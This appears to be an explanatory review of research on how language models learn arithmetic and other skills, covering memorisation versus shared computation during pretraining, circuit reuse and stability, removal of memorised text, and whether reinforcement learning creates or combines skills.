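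*Modular Arithmetic* (2025) found separate groups of neurons for the units, tens and hundreds digits in a range of models. Changing one group selectively changed that digit of the answer. The paper presents this as evidence that the models use a structured process that goes beyond heuristics. But heuristics for particular digits could also form such groups, so the finding is better evidence of how a model's heuristics are organised than of whether it uses them.

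The accounts overlap only partly. Some neurons and features respond to identical numbers or to answers that begin with certain digits, and circles don't describe these well. The accounts also differ on how the model first combines the two numbers. Rotation would apply one procedure to every pair, while Claude's last-digit path uses stored pairs. The evidence for stored pairs comes from a different model, but it is more direct, because nobody has isolated the rotation in a language model.

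Language models seem to do arithmetic through many partial calculations that share a representation of numbers, rather than through a table of whole sums or an exact algorithm like the one taught in schools. Other tasks seem to use that representation too. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) trained probes, simple tools that read information from a model's internal values, on ordinary additions in a Llama model. The probes found similar patterns when the model worked with hours, months and weekdays. But reuse seems to have limits, because *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) summarises earlier work in which switching off arithmetic neurons severely damaged arithmetic but left many other abilities mostly intact.

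### Newer evidence on how number skills develop

The studies of the helix and of Claude examined finished models, so they can't show what came before. *Convergent Evolution* found that number representations grow smoothly during pretraining, and also tested where they come from. The researchers trained one model on ordinary text and another on text whose numbers they had replaced at random, preserving only how common each number was. Both models developed repeating patterns with periods of 2, 5 and 10, but a simple classifier could read a number's last digit only from the model trained on ordinary text. Repeating patterns alone are therefore weak evidence that a model can use them, which makes the intervention tests on the helix important.

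The researchers then trained both models on sums of six- and nine-digit numbers, and the one pretrained on ordinary text learned much faster. Pretraining seems to have given it a representation it could build on to learn addition. This fits the idea of reusable parts, but it doesn't show that those parts replaced memorised sums.

Comparing quantities, a related skill, provides a clearer case of replacement. Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, asked models questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. A model could name the country it has seen more often, which would be France, or always choose the first or last one mentioned. To answer reliably, it has to use the countries' areas.

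The researchers trained models with 163 million parameters on ordinary text plus a small share of written comparisons. At each checkpoint, they measured how well word frequency, position and the true values predicted the model's choices. When comparisons made up 0.1% of the text, frequency was the best predictor at first, peaking after about 200 steps. Position then became the best predictor, and the true values began to matter after about 2,500 steps. At 0.01%, the models never progressed from position to the true values. At 1%, they went straight from frequency to the true values.

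Chan and colleagues found the same order in OLMo-2 models with up to 32 billion parameters, trained on natural text without added comparisons. Not every phase appeared in every task or at every size. When the researchers changed the small models' training text so that all countries appeared about equally often, the frequency phase became much weaker. This shows that the training text helps determine which heuristics a model learns first.

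The replacement was incomplete, because late in training the small models were still more accurate when the right answer was also the more common name. In the early phases, the models preferred common names, which is a heuristic rather than a set of memorised answers. The measurements also cover only the models' choices and not their internal mechanisms, so they cannot distinguish a model that had memorised the result of every comparison from one that recalled two areas and compared them.

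Choosing the more common name gives a wrong answer whenever the larger country is mentioned less often, so training can reduce errors by weakening that heuristic. In Pythia's arithmetic, by contrast, a rule that favours numbers between 150 and 180 when the answer lies in that range is correct every time it applies, so training can keep it while adding more precise rules. Whether a model replaces its early heuristics or builds on them may depend on how often they conflict with the right answer.

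## In full-scale pretraining, does memorised material give way to shared computation?

Arithmetic is only one skill, but the gradual-replacement answer covers everything a model learns in pretraining. *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* tests that answer on a full-scale run. Ziyue Li, Chenrui Fan and Tianyi Zhou of the University of Maryland followed the 7-billion-parameter model OLMoE through its training and concluded that it memorised texts first, generalised later, and processed related texts in increasingly similar ways.

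### How a mixture-of-experts model works

OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model. In an ordinary transformer layer, one MLP processes every token. A mixture-of-experts layer has many smaller MLPs, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. A router scores every expert using the list of numbers that represents the token, then turns the scores into weights that add up to one. The experts with the largest weights process the token, and the layer multiplies each expert's output by its weight and adds the results.

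This design gives researchers a simple record of which parts of the model handled a text. Li, Fan and Zhou averaged each expert's weight over all the tokens in a text, then kept the highest-weighted experts in each layer until their weights added up to 70%. The text's pathway is the list of these experts for each layer, joined from the first layer to the last.

They compared two pathways by edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. For example, if one text uses experts 3, 1 and 5 in some layer and another uses 3, 5 and 8, the distance for that layer is two, because deleting 1 and adding 8 turns the first list into the second.

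### Did OLMoE memorise first and generalise later?

The researchers examined ten evenly spaced checkpoints, using 10,000 training texts in each of four areas: mathematics, code, common sense and organic chemistry. They counted a text as memorised from a given checkpoint if, there and at every later checkpoint, its average loss per token was

- no higher than a threshold ε, and
- within 0.05 of its value at the end of training.

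They set ε separately for each area, so that 20 to 25% of the texts qualified before the final checkpoint.

To measure generalisation, they briefly trained each checkpoint to follow instructions and then tested it on benchmark questions from the same area, leaving out the 10% that the model seemed most likely to have seen in training. They counted a question as generalised from the point after which the model got it wrong at most once.

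During pretraining, OLMoE reached a low, stable loss on different texts at different times, rather than memorising everything and then generalising at one moment. Benchmark scores began to rise steadily only after the loss was low and stable on many texts. Mathematics and code required many more such texts than the other two areas tested.

The researchers then grouped the training texts by when the model memorised them and the questions by when it generalised to them. They matched each group of texts with a group of questions about similar content. In four matched pairs from mathematics, the loss on the texts levelled off before accuracy on the questions jumped, and the delay was longer for texts the model memorised later. The researchers call this local grokking.

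The main problem is that a low loss doesn't show that the model stored the text. The researchers varied their loss threshold, ε, from 1.5 to 2.0 to check how much it mattered. At those losses, the geometric mean of the model's probabilities for the correct tokens is between 14% and 22%. A model could reach that level on a fairly predictable text without storing anything specific to it.

OLMoE could even reach low loss on a text before training on it. The researchers acknowledge this and say that the model does so by combining what it learned elsewhere. Earlier studies might have called this generalisation, which seems the right name. The delay may therefore separate two kinds of generalisation, predicting ordinary mathematical writing and solving mathematical problems, and it would not be surprising if the second took longer. Applying the same rule for memorisation to similar texts held out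 of training would help test this. If just as many of them counted as memorised, the rule would be measuring how predictable a text is.

The way the researchers selected their groups could also produce apparent delays. They defined each group of memorised texts by a checkpoint after which loss stays nearly flat, and each group of questions by a checkpoint at which accuracy rises. A graph of one group of each kind will therefore always show a plateau and a jump, and only their order is informative. The researchers concentrated on texts that the model had memorised early, because these left more checkpoints to study, but this also left more time for a jump to come after the plateau than before it.

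The matching is meant to rule out such coincidences, but it compares the average content of whole groups within one area, and those averages may differ very little. If the delays were just as long after pairing the groups at random, they would not be evidence of a link between particular texts and particular questions. In the two areas with multiple-choice questions, lucky guesses could also be mistaken for late generalisation. With four options, a model that only guesses will be right at both of the last two checkpoints on about one question in 16.

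The checkpoints are also about 500 billion tokens apart, so an apparent jump could have taken a tenth of the run. The study makes a reasonable case that OLMoE got good at predicting text in an area well before it could answer questions about that area, but it doesn't show that the model had memorised the text in between.

### Do related texts come to share experts?

The findings about pathways are more useful because they depend less on the word "memorised". Early in training, nearly all texts took the same route through the experts, and then the routes diverged. After the loss on a group of texts levelled off, the routes within that group became more alike again. They converged most in the early layers, but became more varied in the last layer.

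Two checks make it less likely that the convergence was a side effect of how the router developed. The distance between mathematical texts and code rose and fell without a consistent trend, so the convergence was confined to related texts. How evenly the model spread its work over the experts explained only about 6% of the variation in distance. The researchers also found the same convergence in a 55-million-parameter model they had trained themselves.

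This is evidence that related texts come to share more of the model's computation. But the composition claim is about micro-skills that serve different tasks. Mathematics and code should have some of these in common, so the lack of a trend between them does not support that part of the claim. Sharing experts is also a weak form of reuse, since two texts can pass through the same expert and activate different neurons in it. The researchers did not switch off experts to see which tasks depended on them. The convergence also does not show that shared computation replaced memorised material, because a model could route texts alike and still keep everything it had stored about each one.

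The researchers suggest using pathways to monitor generalisation during training, because the distance between them correlated with benchmark accuracy at between −0.93 and −0.98. They calculated these correlations only over checkpoints where accuracy had already begun to rise, so each is based on fewer than ten points. Any two quantities that change steadily during training will be strongly correlated over so few points, so the number of tokens the model had been trained on might have correlated with accuracy nearly as well. They also prove that simpler routing lowers a bound on the error of a one-layer model, but the proof assumes that the router is fixed, so it can't explain why routes become simpler.

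### Circuits that became less consistent

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, found what looks like the opposite trend in OLMo-2-1B, an ordinary transformer with about 1 billion parameters. They used six tasks:

- adding two-digit numbers
- evaluating expressions such as "true and (false or true)"
- the task of completing a sentence with the right one of two names
- answering a multiple-choice question about an object's colour, which the prompt states
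- an easy and a hard set of school science questions

The model has 272 components, made up of 256 attention heads and 16 MLPs. For each of 500 examples per task, the researchers estimated how much each component affected the right answer, using a faster approximation to causal tracing. The top 10%, or about 27 components, formed that example's circuit. The task's circuit contained the components that appeared in at least 95% of these individual circuits. They then defined two measures:

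reuse = the average share of an example's circuit that also belongs to the task's circuit

necessity = (accuracy without a random set of components − accuracy without the task's circuit) / accuracy of the intact model

The random set has the same number of heads and MLPs as the circuit, all taken from outside it. For example, if accuracy is 80% for the intact model, 60% with a random set removed, and 20% with the circuit removed, necessity is (60 − 20)/80, or 0.5. Reuse here means that examples of the same task use the same components, whether or not different tasks share them.

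Reuse was highest in the first 32 billion tokens of training, at 44 to 67% depending on the task. It then fell, mostly between 76 and 399 billion tokens. For the rest of the main stage, which lasted about 4 trillion tokens, it was 19 to 26% on names, 7 to 19% on addition, and no more than 15% on the other tasks.

Training ended with an annealing stage, in which developers reduced the learning rate while training on about 51 billion tokens of carefully selected text. Li and Subramani examined two versions of this stage. Accuracy rose from 2% to 37% on addition, from 27% to 60% on the easy science questions, and from 38% to 98% on colours. They think the accuracy gains probably occurred because the selected text contained more material resembling the tests. Reuse rose to between 30 and 33% on colours but fell to 7% on names.

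This model gained much of its measured ability in little more than 1% of its training, just after its developers had changed both the data and the learning rate. The gain was sudden relative to the whole run, but we can't tell from it how the model would have developed without those changes.

Necessity is harder to interpret because the model was near chance on addition, colours and science for most of the run, so removing a circuit could hardly make it worse. The name task gives the clearest result. With a larger circuit, made from the top 30% of components for each example, necessity was 50 to 70% from 9 billion tokens to the end of the main stage, then fell to 9 to 13% after annealing. This fixed set of components therefore mattered much less for names at the end.

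### Do the two studies contradict each other?

Early in training, both models processed different inputs in similar ways. OLMoE sent nearly all texts along the same route, and OLMo-2-1B used much the same components for every example of a task. OLMo-2-1B could not yet do most of the tasks, so this consistency was probably not a sign of reusable skills. A model that has learned little may process most prompts in the same way.

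The results differ later in training, when OLMoE's pathways converged within each area while reuse in OLMo-2-1B stayed low. Part of the difference may come from the strict 95% requirement. If each of 29 components appeared in 94% of the individual circuits, those circuits would be nearly identical but reuse would be zero, so low reuse in OLMo-2-1B doesn't mean that each example had its own unrelated circuit. In five other fully trained models, Li and Subramani found average reuse of about 61% when a component had to appear in 85% of the circuits, and 39% when it had to appear in all of them.

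The fall is evidence against the simple view that the model gradually settles on one fixed circuit for each task. It is consistent with a model that keeps a shared core and adds specialised parts for different examples.

Li and Subramani also tested sharing between tasks in the five finished models, which have 2 to 4 billion parameters. When they treated whole heads and MLPs as the components, switching off another task's circuit did almost as much damage as switching off the task's own, with an average difference of 0.7 percentage points. When they used individual neurons, the difference was 29.4 points. But typically only about 4% of an example's circuit belonged to the task's circuit, even though a neuron had to appear in only half the task's examples to be included.

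These results make it risky to treat overlapping circuits as evidence of shared micro-skills. In one Llama model, the circuits for all six tasks shared 17 components. Fourteen were whole MLPs, each containing thousands of neurons, and the other three were attention heads, one of which was an attention sink. Such components may be necessary for almost anything the model does. A component would be better evidence of a shared micro-skill if removing it reduced performance on the tasks that require the skill but not on the others.

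The measured overlap between circuits also depends on the method used to find them. Two methods applied to the same task produced circuits that overlapped by 0.23, where 1 means identical. With one of those methods, the circuits for different tasks overlapped by 0.56. Conclusions about how much circuits share should therefore rest on more than one method.

### Removing memorised text from a finished model

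A finished model still contains a lot of memorised text. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) tested how much the model's other abilities depend on the weights that store this text. The researchers, from Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, mainly used the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo-2.

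Their method relies on curvature, which measures how sharply the loss rises when the weights move in some direction. Moving the weights in the direction a memorised passage depends on can greatly increase the loss on that passage. But other passages depend on other directions, so the effect almost disappears when averaged over many texts. For example, a direction with a curvature of 1,000 for one text in a million and zero for the rest has an average curvature of only 0.001, while a direction with a curvature of 1 for every text has an average of 1. A higher average curvature is therefore a sign that more texts use a direction.

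The researchers split each weight matrix W into simple pieces:

W = sum of C_ij × u_i v_jᵀ.

Each v_j is a pattern in the numbers entering the matrix, each u_i is a pattern in how changes to the matrix's output affect the loss, and C_ij is how strongly the two are connected. The estimated curvature of a piece is λ_i × μ_j, where λ_i and μ_j measure how strongly the two patterns occur across ordinary text. The researchers kept the pieces with the highest curvature, enough to account for 60% of the total, and set the rest to zero. They edited two of the three MLP matrices in three of the model's 32 layers.

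To measure recitation, they gave the model 64 tokens from passages it had memorised and checked whether it produced the next 48 exactly. This is a much stricter test of memorisation than the low loss used for OLMoE. The edit reduced exact recitation from 99.9% to 3.4%, and from 99.9% to 16.1% on a separate set of famous quotations. Other abilities suffered to different degrees:

| Ability | Share of original accuracy kept |
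|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering from a text in the prompt | 93–99% |
| Recalling facts | 74–86% |
| Mathematics with a lot of arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised passages | 3–16% |

On one maths word problem, the edited model wrote the same steps as before but gave 20 + 80 + 160 as 220 instead of 260. Its accuracy at recalling facts barely changed for common kinds, such as a country's largest city, but fell by 78% for who runs a company.

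This is good evidence that memorised passages and at least some forms of reasoning coexist in a finished model, as Fu hypothesised, and depend on partly separate weights. It also rules out complete displacement of these passages, since the weights still stored them at the end of training. It can't show how many other passages the model memorised and then lost during training.

Merullo and colleagues got a similar result with an image model they trained on data in which 10% of the images had random labels. Before the edit, the model gave the false label for 82% of those images and the true label for 10.5%. After the edit, it gave the false label for 3.5% and the true label for 66.5%. The model had kept the ability to recognise the images while memorising false labels for them, much as the small networks trained on false sums could still add.

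The damage to arithmetic is harder to interpret. It fits the finding that language models add using many narrow heuristics, because a rule that helps with few sums should have low average curvature. But a precise general mechanism, such as rotation around the number helix, might also have low average curvature because ordinary text seldom needs it. Merullo and colleagues acknowledge that they can't distinguish these explanations with their method. Low curvature shows that few texts use a piece of the weights, but it doesn't show that the piece stores particular examples.

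The edit also made the model worse at predicting ordinary text. The geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to the correct tokens fell from 5.3% to 4.4%. The researchers chose the layers and strength of the edit to reduce recitation while preserving general performance, so some preservation was expected, but that choice doesn't explain why logic survived so much better than arithmetic. They warn that memorised passages may resurface if the model is trained further.

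Because the study edited finished models, it doesn't show whether the balance between memorised and shared weights shifted during training. Researchers could test this by making the same edit at each checkpoint. If removing the low-curvature components harmed reasoning early in training but not later, that would be strong evidence for gradual replacement. If the model could still do logic after the edit from the first checkpoint at which it had the ability, then its logic probably never depended on memorised material.

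### A direction between recall and reasoning

If a model has both stored answers and more general methods, something must determine which it relies on. Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for a signal of this kind in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They compared questions that mainly require reasoning with questions that mainly require recall, and calculated

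r = average internal state on reasoning questions − average internal state on recall questions.

The internal state is the model's list of numbers at the last token of the question, just before it starts to answer. The difference in this state between reasoning questions and memory questions defines a direction, and a question's position along it indicates which type it resembles. The two types separated clearly across subjects and languages. In Llama 3, a question's position correlated at 0.84 with GPT-4o's score for how much reasoning the question needed. Programming tasks, which need both reasoning and memory, fell near the boundary.

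The researchers pushed the models along this direction while they answered, towards reasoning on reasoning questions and towards recall on recall questions. Accuracy gains ranged from 0 to 15.5 percentage points. Llama 3 went from 49.0% to 53.1% on a set of school mathematics problems. When the researchers pushed the models towards recall instead, accuracy fell less on the original problems than on versions with numbers and other details changed. We would expect this if the models had memorised some of the originals.

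These results fit a model that keeps both abilities and relies more on one or the other. But the researchers sorted the questions by what they seemed to require, not by how the model answered them, so the direction could just mark questions that need a calculation. Pushing along it might then improve the answers without switching the model between two mechanisms.

Their closer look at errors has a similar weakness. They selected 184 questions that Llama 3 had got wrong and whose positions didn't match their type. When they pushed the positions towards the matching side, the model got 21% of the questions right. Because the model had got all of these questions wrong to begin with, its score could only rise, so this result needs a comparison with pushes in random directions.

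In three of the four model families, the pattern was very similar before and after the models were trained to follow instructions, so it probably forms during pretraining, though Hong and colleagues did not trace when. If models gradually replace memory with reasoning, their representation of the same question should move along this direction as training continues, and the effect of pushing the model along it should change too.

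### Stable circuits, and abilities that fade

Another way to look for general mechanisms is to test whether a model uses the same circuit for every version of a task. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, did this without deciding in advance which parts of the model belong to a circuit. Sun estimated how much disrupting each connection in the model would change performance, then ranked the connections by that effect. A circuit is stable if the rankings for different versions of the task are strongly correlated.

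Sun applied this to Gemma 2 2B, using 64 types of addition problem that differed in the number of digits in each number. If the model had one general method, it should use the same circuit to add a two-digit number and an eight-digit number in either order. Instead, the rankings formed about five groups, with problems that put the longer number first separate from those that put it second. Reversing the order sometimes changed accuracy by more than 20%. With a looser standard of similarity, all 64 types joined into one group, which suggests that the circuits share a common core, with different extra parts for different kinds of problem.

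*Understanding Knowledge Acquisition and Release in Language Models via Circuits* (ICLR 2026) extends this idea to changes during training. It proposes that grokking happens when a circuit becomes more stable across the parts of a task, and forgetting when it becomes less stable. The paper reports supporting evidence from Llama 3.2 1B on factual recall, logic and common-sense reasoning. OLMo-2-1B fits this proposal only in part. During annealing, the circuit for colours became more consistent as accuracy rose, but Li and Subramani report no similar change for addition, which also improved a lot.

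Circuit stability would be a useful measure of whether reusable circuits replace memorised patterns, because it can fall as well as rise. Researchers also have to measure accuracy on new cases, because a stable circuit need not be general. For example, a model that gives every addition problem the same wrong answer could have a very stable circuit.

A model can stop giving an answer before its weights lose it. *How Do LLMs Acquire New Knowledge?* (2025) reports that when GPT-2 Small was trained further on new facts, more than 60% of the connections in its circuits for recalling facts changed. Mixing in some of the original examples reduced forgetting and brought parts of the earlier circuits back into use. The paper infers that a model can keep the potential to reactivate knowledge it seems to have forgotten. However, the original examples could also have taught the model the facts again.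 Recovering the facts from far fewer examples than the model first needed would be better evidence that the weights still held them.

General rules can fade too, even when the mixture of training text stays the same. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026) argues that whether a rule survives pretraining depends on the amount of training data relative to the model's size and on how often the text supports the rule. Varma and colleagues caused small networks to lose a general rule in a similar way. In a language model, a rule that few texts support could disappear while the model gets better at everything else.

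## Does reinforcement learning teach new skills or combine existing ones?

Since late 2024, much of language models' progress in mathematics and programming has come from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, a stage that follows pretraining. If pretraining supplies the micro-skills, reinforcement learning might teach a model to combine them.

The model receives a problem and writes several complete attempts at it, each with its working and a final answer. A program then checks each answer, or runs tests on it if the answer is code, and gives a reward of 1 for a correct one and 0 for anything else. GRPO, a widely used version of the method, compares the attempts at the same problem:

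advantage = (reward for this attempt − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.

Training makes the tokens in an attempt more likely if the attempt's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. If two of 16 attempts are correct, each correct attempt has an advantage of 2.65 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.38. If all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

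As with two-hop questions, a model that writes down an intermediate result can use it in the next forward pass, so the same layers can carry out each step in turn. Reinforcement learning could therefore improve reasoning a great deal just by teaching the model which step to write next, without making it better at any single step.

### Can the base model already solve the problems?

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argue that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce. They measured pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model has a chance p of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of solving it within k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

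Suppose a test has two problems. The base model, which has had only pretraining, solves each on 5% of attempts. After reinforcement learning, the model solves the first on 90% of attempts and never solves the second.

| Attempts allowed | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 45% |
| 10 | 40% | 50% |
| 100 | 99% | 50% |

The trained model is much better on a single attempt, but the base model can solve more problems.

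Yue and colleagues found this pattern in maths, programming and problems that include images. On one set of maths problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when both had 128 attempts. In another experiment, the share of training problems solved in one attempt (pass@1) rose from 26.1% to 42.5% during training, while the share solved within 256 attempts (pass@256) fell.

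The base models' successes don't seem to be lucky guesses. The researchers read one base model's working on the hardest school mathematics problems it had solved, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of 25. Programming tests, which are nearly impossible to pass by guessing, showed the same pattern. Distillation, which trains a model on solutions written by a stronger model, did raise pass@k well above the base model's.

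This is good evidence about those models and training runs, but pass@k can't sharply distinguish old skills from new ones. A language model gives every possible text a probability above zero, so any model would eventually solve any problem with unlimited attempts. Also, when a base model already solves most of a benchmark within a few hundred attempts, reinforcement learning has little room to add anything.

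### New combinations of known functions

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, designed an experiment to avoid that problem. They invented names for 25 functions that change a string of letters. One removes repeated letters, so "hello" becomes "helo", and another reverses the string. They first taught Llama 3.1 8B what each function does. Then, without showing the definitions again, they used reinforcement learning to train it on problems that combine two functions, such as removing the repeated letter from "hello" and then reversing the result. The tests used functions that the model had learned individually but that had not appeared during reinforcement learning.

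For comparison, they tried rejection fine-tuning, in which the model makes attempts and then learns to imitate only the correct ones.

| Second stage of training | Accuracy on two functions | Accuracy on three functions |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | Below 25% | Near zero |
| Rejection fine-tuning on pairs | 15% | 2.6% at most |
| Reinforcement learning on pairs | 64% | 27% |

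On problems with five functions, the advantage over the model from the first stage grew from 4 percentage points with one attempt to about 25 with 1,024. Yue and colleagues found the opposite. On problems with one or two functions, the advantage shrank with more attempts, as in their study.

The kinds of mistakes changed too. On three-function problems, the first-stage model ignored the combination more than half the time. After reinforcement learning on pairs of functions, it never did, and most of its remaining mistakes came from applying a single function wrongly.

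The training also carried over to Countdown, a game where players combine given numbers to reach a target. Reinforcement learning on strings raised accuracy on three-number problems from about 17% to 35%, although the model had no reinforcement learning on Countdown. A model that had not first learned the game's basic skills failed completely. So the model learned something about combining steps that it could apply to different skills.

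It is less clear that this ability was new. Llama's pretraining data probably included a lot of code with nested functions. The first stage trained the model on about 116,000 worked answers, all to single-function problems, which may have taught it to stop after one function. Reinforcement learning could have partly restored an ability the model had before that stage.

### When the training fails to combine skills

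Other experiments have found much less improvement in combining skills. *OMEGA* (2025) used reinforcement learning on separate mathematical skills, and models improved a lot on each skill but mostly failed on problems that needed two of them. This agrees with the poor results Yuan and colleagues got from training on single functions. *Select and Improve* (2026) is harder to reconcile with their work, because it trained models directly on problems with three to five parts, and they improved only if earlier supervised training had included two-part examples.

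The frequency of rewards may explain the difference. Yuan and colleagues started with pairs, and their model must have solved some of them by itself, or it would have had no rewards to learn from. Correct attempts at longer problems are rarer. In *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), accuracy stayed below 3% when the model was trained with reinforcement learning on chains of four string functions. Supervised training on combinations brought accuracy to about 40%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to about 50%.

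In that experiment, most of the ability came from supervised examples. In *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, Ma and Anand (2026) conclude from experiments on writing programs that reinforcement learning maintains the ability to combine functions but doesn't extend it to longer combinations. *Composition-RL* (2026) provides evidence that it can. It joined existing problems in pairs, so that solving the second required the answer to the first. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on these pairs got 69% of three-part problems right, compared with 40% for a model trained on the original problems. At 30 billion parameters, the scores were 78% and 58%.

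Models that learn to combine skills learn some kinds of combination before others. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) tracked this on the arithmetic puzzle Countdown in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* Models mastered balanced expressions, such as (8 − 2) × (3 + 1), before deeply nested ones. Among expressions of the same depth, they had the most trouble when the nested part was on the right, as in 8 − (2 × (3 + 1)). If reinforcement learning taught one general ability to combine steps, the shape of the expression should matter less.

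### Turning several steps into one

The studies so far mainly compare scores, but Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, checked every step a model wrote. They pretrained a small transformer on chains of replacements in strings of letters. For example, if "ae" can become "c" and "bc" can become "a", the model can reduce "bae" to "bc" and then to "a". During reinforcement learning, the model had to reduce a long string to a single target letter within 256 tokens. Applying one rule at a time took too many tokens on the harder problems, so the model needed valid shortcuts, such as going straight from "bae" to "a".

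The model first got better at single replacements. Shortcuts that merged successive steps began to increase after about 5,000 training iterations and became more common than single steps at around 12,500. Shortcuts that made two independent replacements at once came later. By the end, most merged steps were ones the model had used at earlier checkpoints, so it had built up a set of reusable procedures.

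Rejection fine-tuning produced many more invalid shortcuts than GRPO. It imitates everything in a successful attempt, including a wrong step that happened to do no harm. GRPO also learns from failures, so a wrong step that is more common in failed attempts becomes less likely.

On the two hardest levels, the pretrained model solved none of 32 problems in 1,024 attempts each, while the model trained with reinforcement learning solved such problems within 16 attempts. But those problems were hard because of the length limit, and the pretrained model might have solved some of them with a higher limit. The experiment therefore shows that reinforcement learning can create shortcuts, but not that it makes unsolvable problems solvable.

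The shortcuts also depended on runs of consecutive reductions in the pretraining text. When the researchers made these runs less common but kept the overall share of reductions the same, the model developed far fewer shortcuts, so seeing individual reductions often was not enough.

Abdulsalam and colleagues found similar shortcuts when Qwen3-4B, a pretrained language model, simplified logical circuits. Training had never required one type of shortcut, but the model applied it correctly on seven of the nine test circuits where it tried it or could have used it. A memorised list of strings would not allow this. The finding is close to the gradual-replacement answer, since the model strengthened small steps and then merged them over thousands of iterations. But the shortcuts replaced longer written procedures, not memorised answers, and the researchers tracked the written steps rather than the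 circuits inside the model that produced them.

### Why rewards can rise suddenly

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, report a much more abrupt change. They asked a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to write programs in an invented language based on a puzzle game about sorting robots by their coloured tape. One set of problems required programs that accept any tape containing a given sequence of colours. The model failed all 128 attempts at each of these problems.

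Ordinary reinforcement learning failed because no attempt earned a reward. The researchers then gave each program partial credit for the share of tests it passed. This stopped helping after about 100 steps, and almost no programs passed every test. The researchers switched back to rewarding only complete success. For about 450 more steps, fewer than 1% of attempts succeeded, and then the success rate rose suddenly to nearly 100%.

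Sun and colleagues call this grokking, but it differs from grokking as defined earlier. The model was failing its training problems throughout the flat stretch, so it had not memorised them first.

The flat stretch may simply reflect how rarely the model earned a reward. Suppose a single internal score s determines the chance of success, p = 1/(1 + e^−s). In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, s then rises on average at a rate proportional to p(1 − p), which is tiny when success is rare. Solving this equation gives the following times, in arbitrary units:

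| Change in success rate | Time needed |
|---|---|
| 0.1% to 1% | 905 |
| 1% to 10% | 95 |
| 10% to 90% | 27 |

The success rate stays below 1% for 88% of the time, then rises sharply. The score also rises faster towards the end, because successes become more frequent, but it follows the same rule throughout. No new mechanism has to form for the success rate to jump. Real models are far more complicated, though. Sun and colleagues did not examine the inside of theirs, and the success rate alone can't show whether a circuit formed suddenly.

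Some of their other results fit this explanation. Reusing earlier successful attempts, which makes rewards less scarce, made the jump come sooner. On a harder set of problems, the model never fully solved one, even with partial credit, and the jump never came. Practice on related problems helped only when they required similar skills. Pattern-matching problems prepared the model for the colour sequences, while equally hard problems that treated colours as numbers did not.

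The mix of training problems can also determine whether a model learns a skill smoothly or suddenly. Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, analysed a simplified transformer that could already perform each individual step and only had to learn to apply the steps in the right order, writing down the result of each. If the training problems increase in length by small factors, success on shorter ones makes the next ones learnable, and progress is steady. If the gaps between lengths are large, performance plateaus and then jumps. Their experiments on multiplying numbers of different lengths showed the same contrast.

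### Does written reasoning move into the weights?

A model that gets good enough at a task might no longer need to write out the steps. Singh, Singha and colleagues looked for this in *Scaling Competence, Shrinking Reasoning* (2025), using reinforcement learning to train models on programming, school mathematics and common-sense questions. The written reasoning grew longer at first, and then accuracy began to rise. The reasoning was longest as accuracy neared its highest level, then got shorter while accuracy stayed about the same. After training, the models kept their accuracy when the researchers switched off the written reasoning.

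This suggests that the model learned in its weights to do work that first required several passes, so it could produce the answer directly. The shortcuts Abdulsalam and colleagues found are a more concrete example, because a model that writes "a" straight after "bae" has to do two replacements without writing the result of the first.

There are simpler explanations for the shorter reasoning. The models may have learned to leave out words that never helped, or to recognise likely answers, especially since some tests were multiple choice. As the answers improved, the written reasoning was correct and complete less often, so it may not show how the models reached those answers. Singh and colleagues warn that the length of the reasoning is only a surface measure. Their paper lists different models in its methods than in its results, which makes the findings harder to check.

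Performance on the other two subjects fell quickly once the reasoning began to shorten. The models seem to have become more specialised, rather than just making their general reasoning more efficient.

### What changes inside the model?

Few studies have compared circuits before and after this kind of training. Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) did so in *Thinking Sparks!*, mapping the circuits of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model every 100 steps. Supervised training on written solutions steadily added attention heads to the circuits, and most of the new heads stayed. GRPO added fewer heads, and many of them dropped out again as the reward rose and fell. In a separate model trained by distillation, about two thirds of the heads in the original circuit remained, along with all its MLPs. The new heads mostly extended the old circuits instead of replacing them.

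The evidence that these heads carry out reasoning is weak. The researchers found them by contrasting typical openings of answers from the original and trained models, such as "To determine" and "Okay, so I have this problem", so the heads may partly reflect writing style. Switching off some of them in the distilled model lowered its score on a 2024 mathematics competition from 30% to 26.6%, a difference of one question out of 30. Doing the same in a larger distilled model raised its score from 40% to 53.3%. Heads near the cutoff for inclusion could also join or leave a circuit after changing only slightly.

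*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) tested more directly whether a base model already has the necessary mechanisms. The base model wrote the text, while signals from a trained reasoning model determined when to push it towards a particular kind of reasoning step. If this combination performs like the trained model, the base and trained models might differ mostly in when they use each kind of step. But the researchers had optimised the pushes to make the base model predict the reasoning model's next tokens, so the pushes could also have supplied some of the missing ability.

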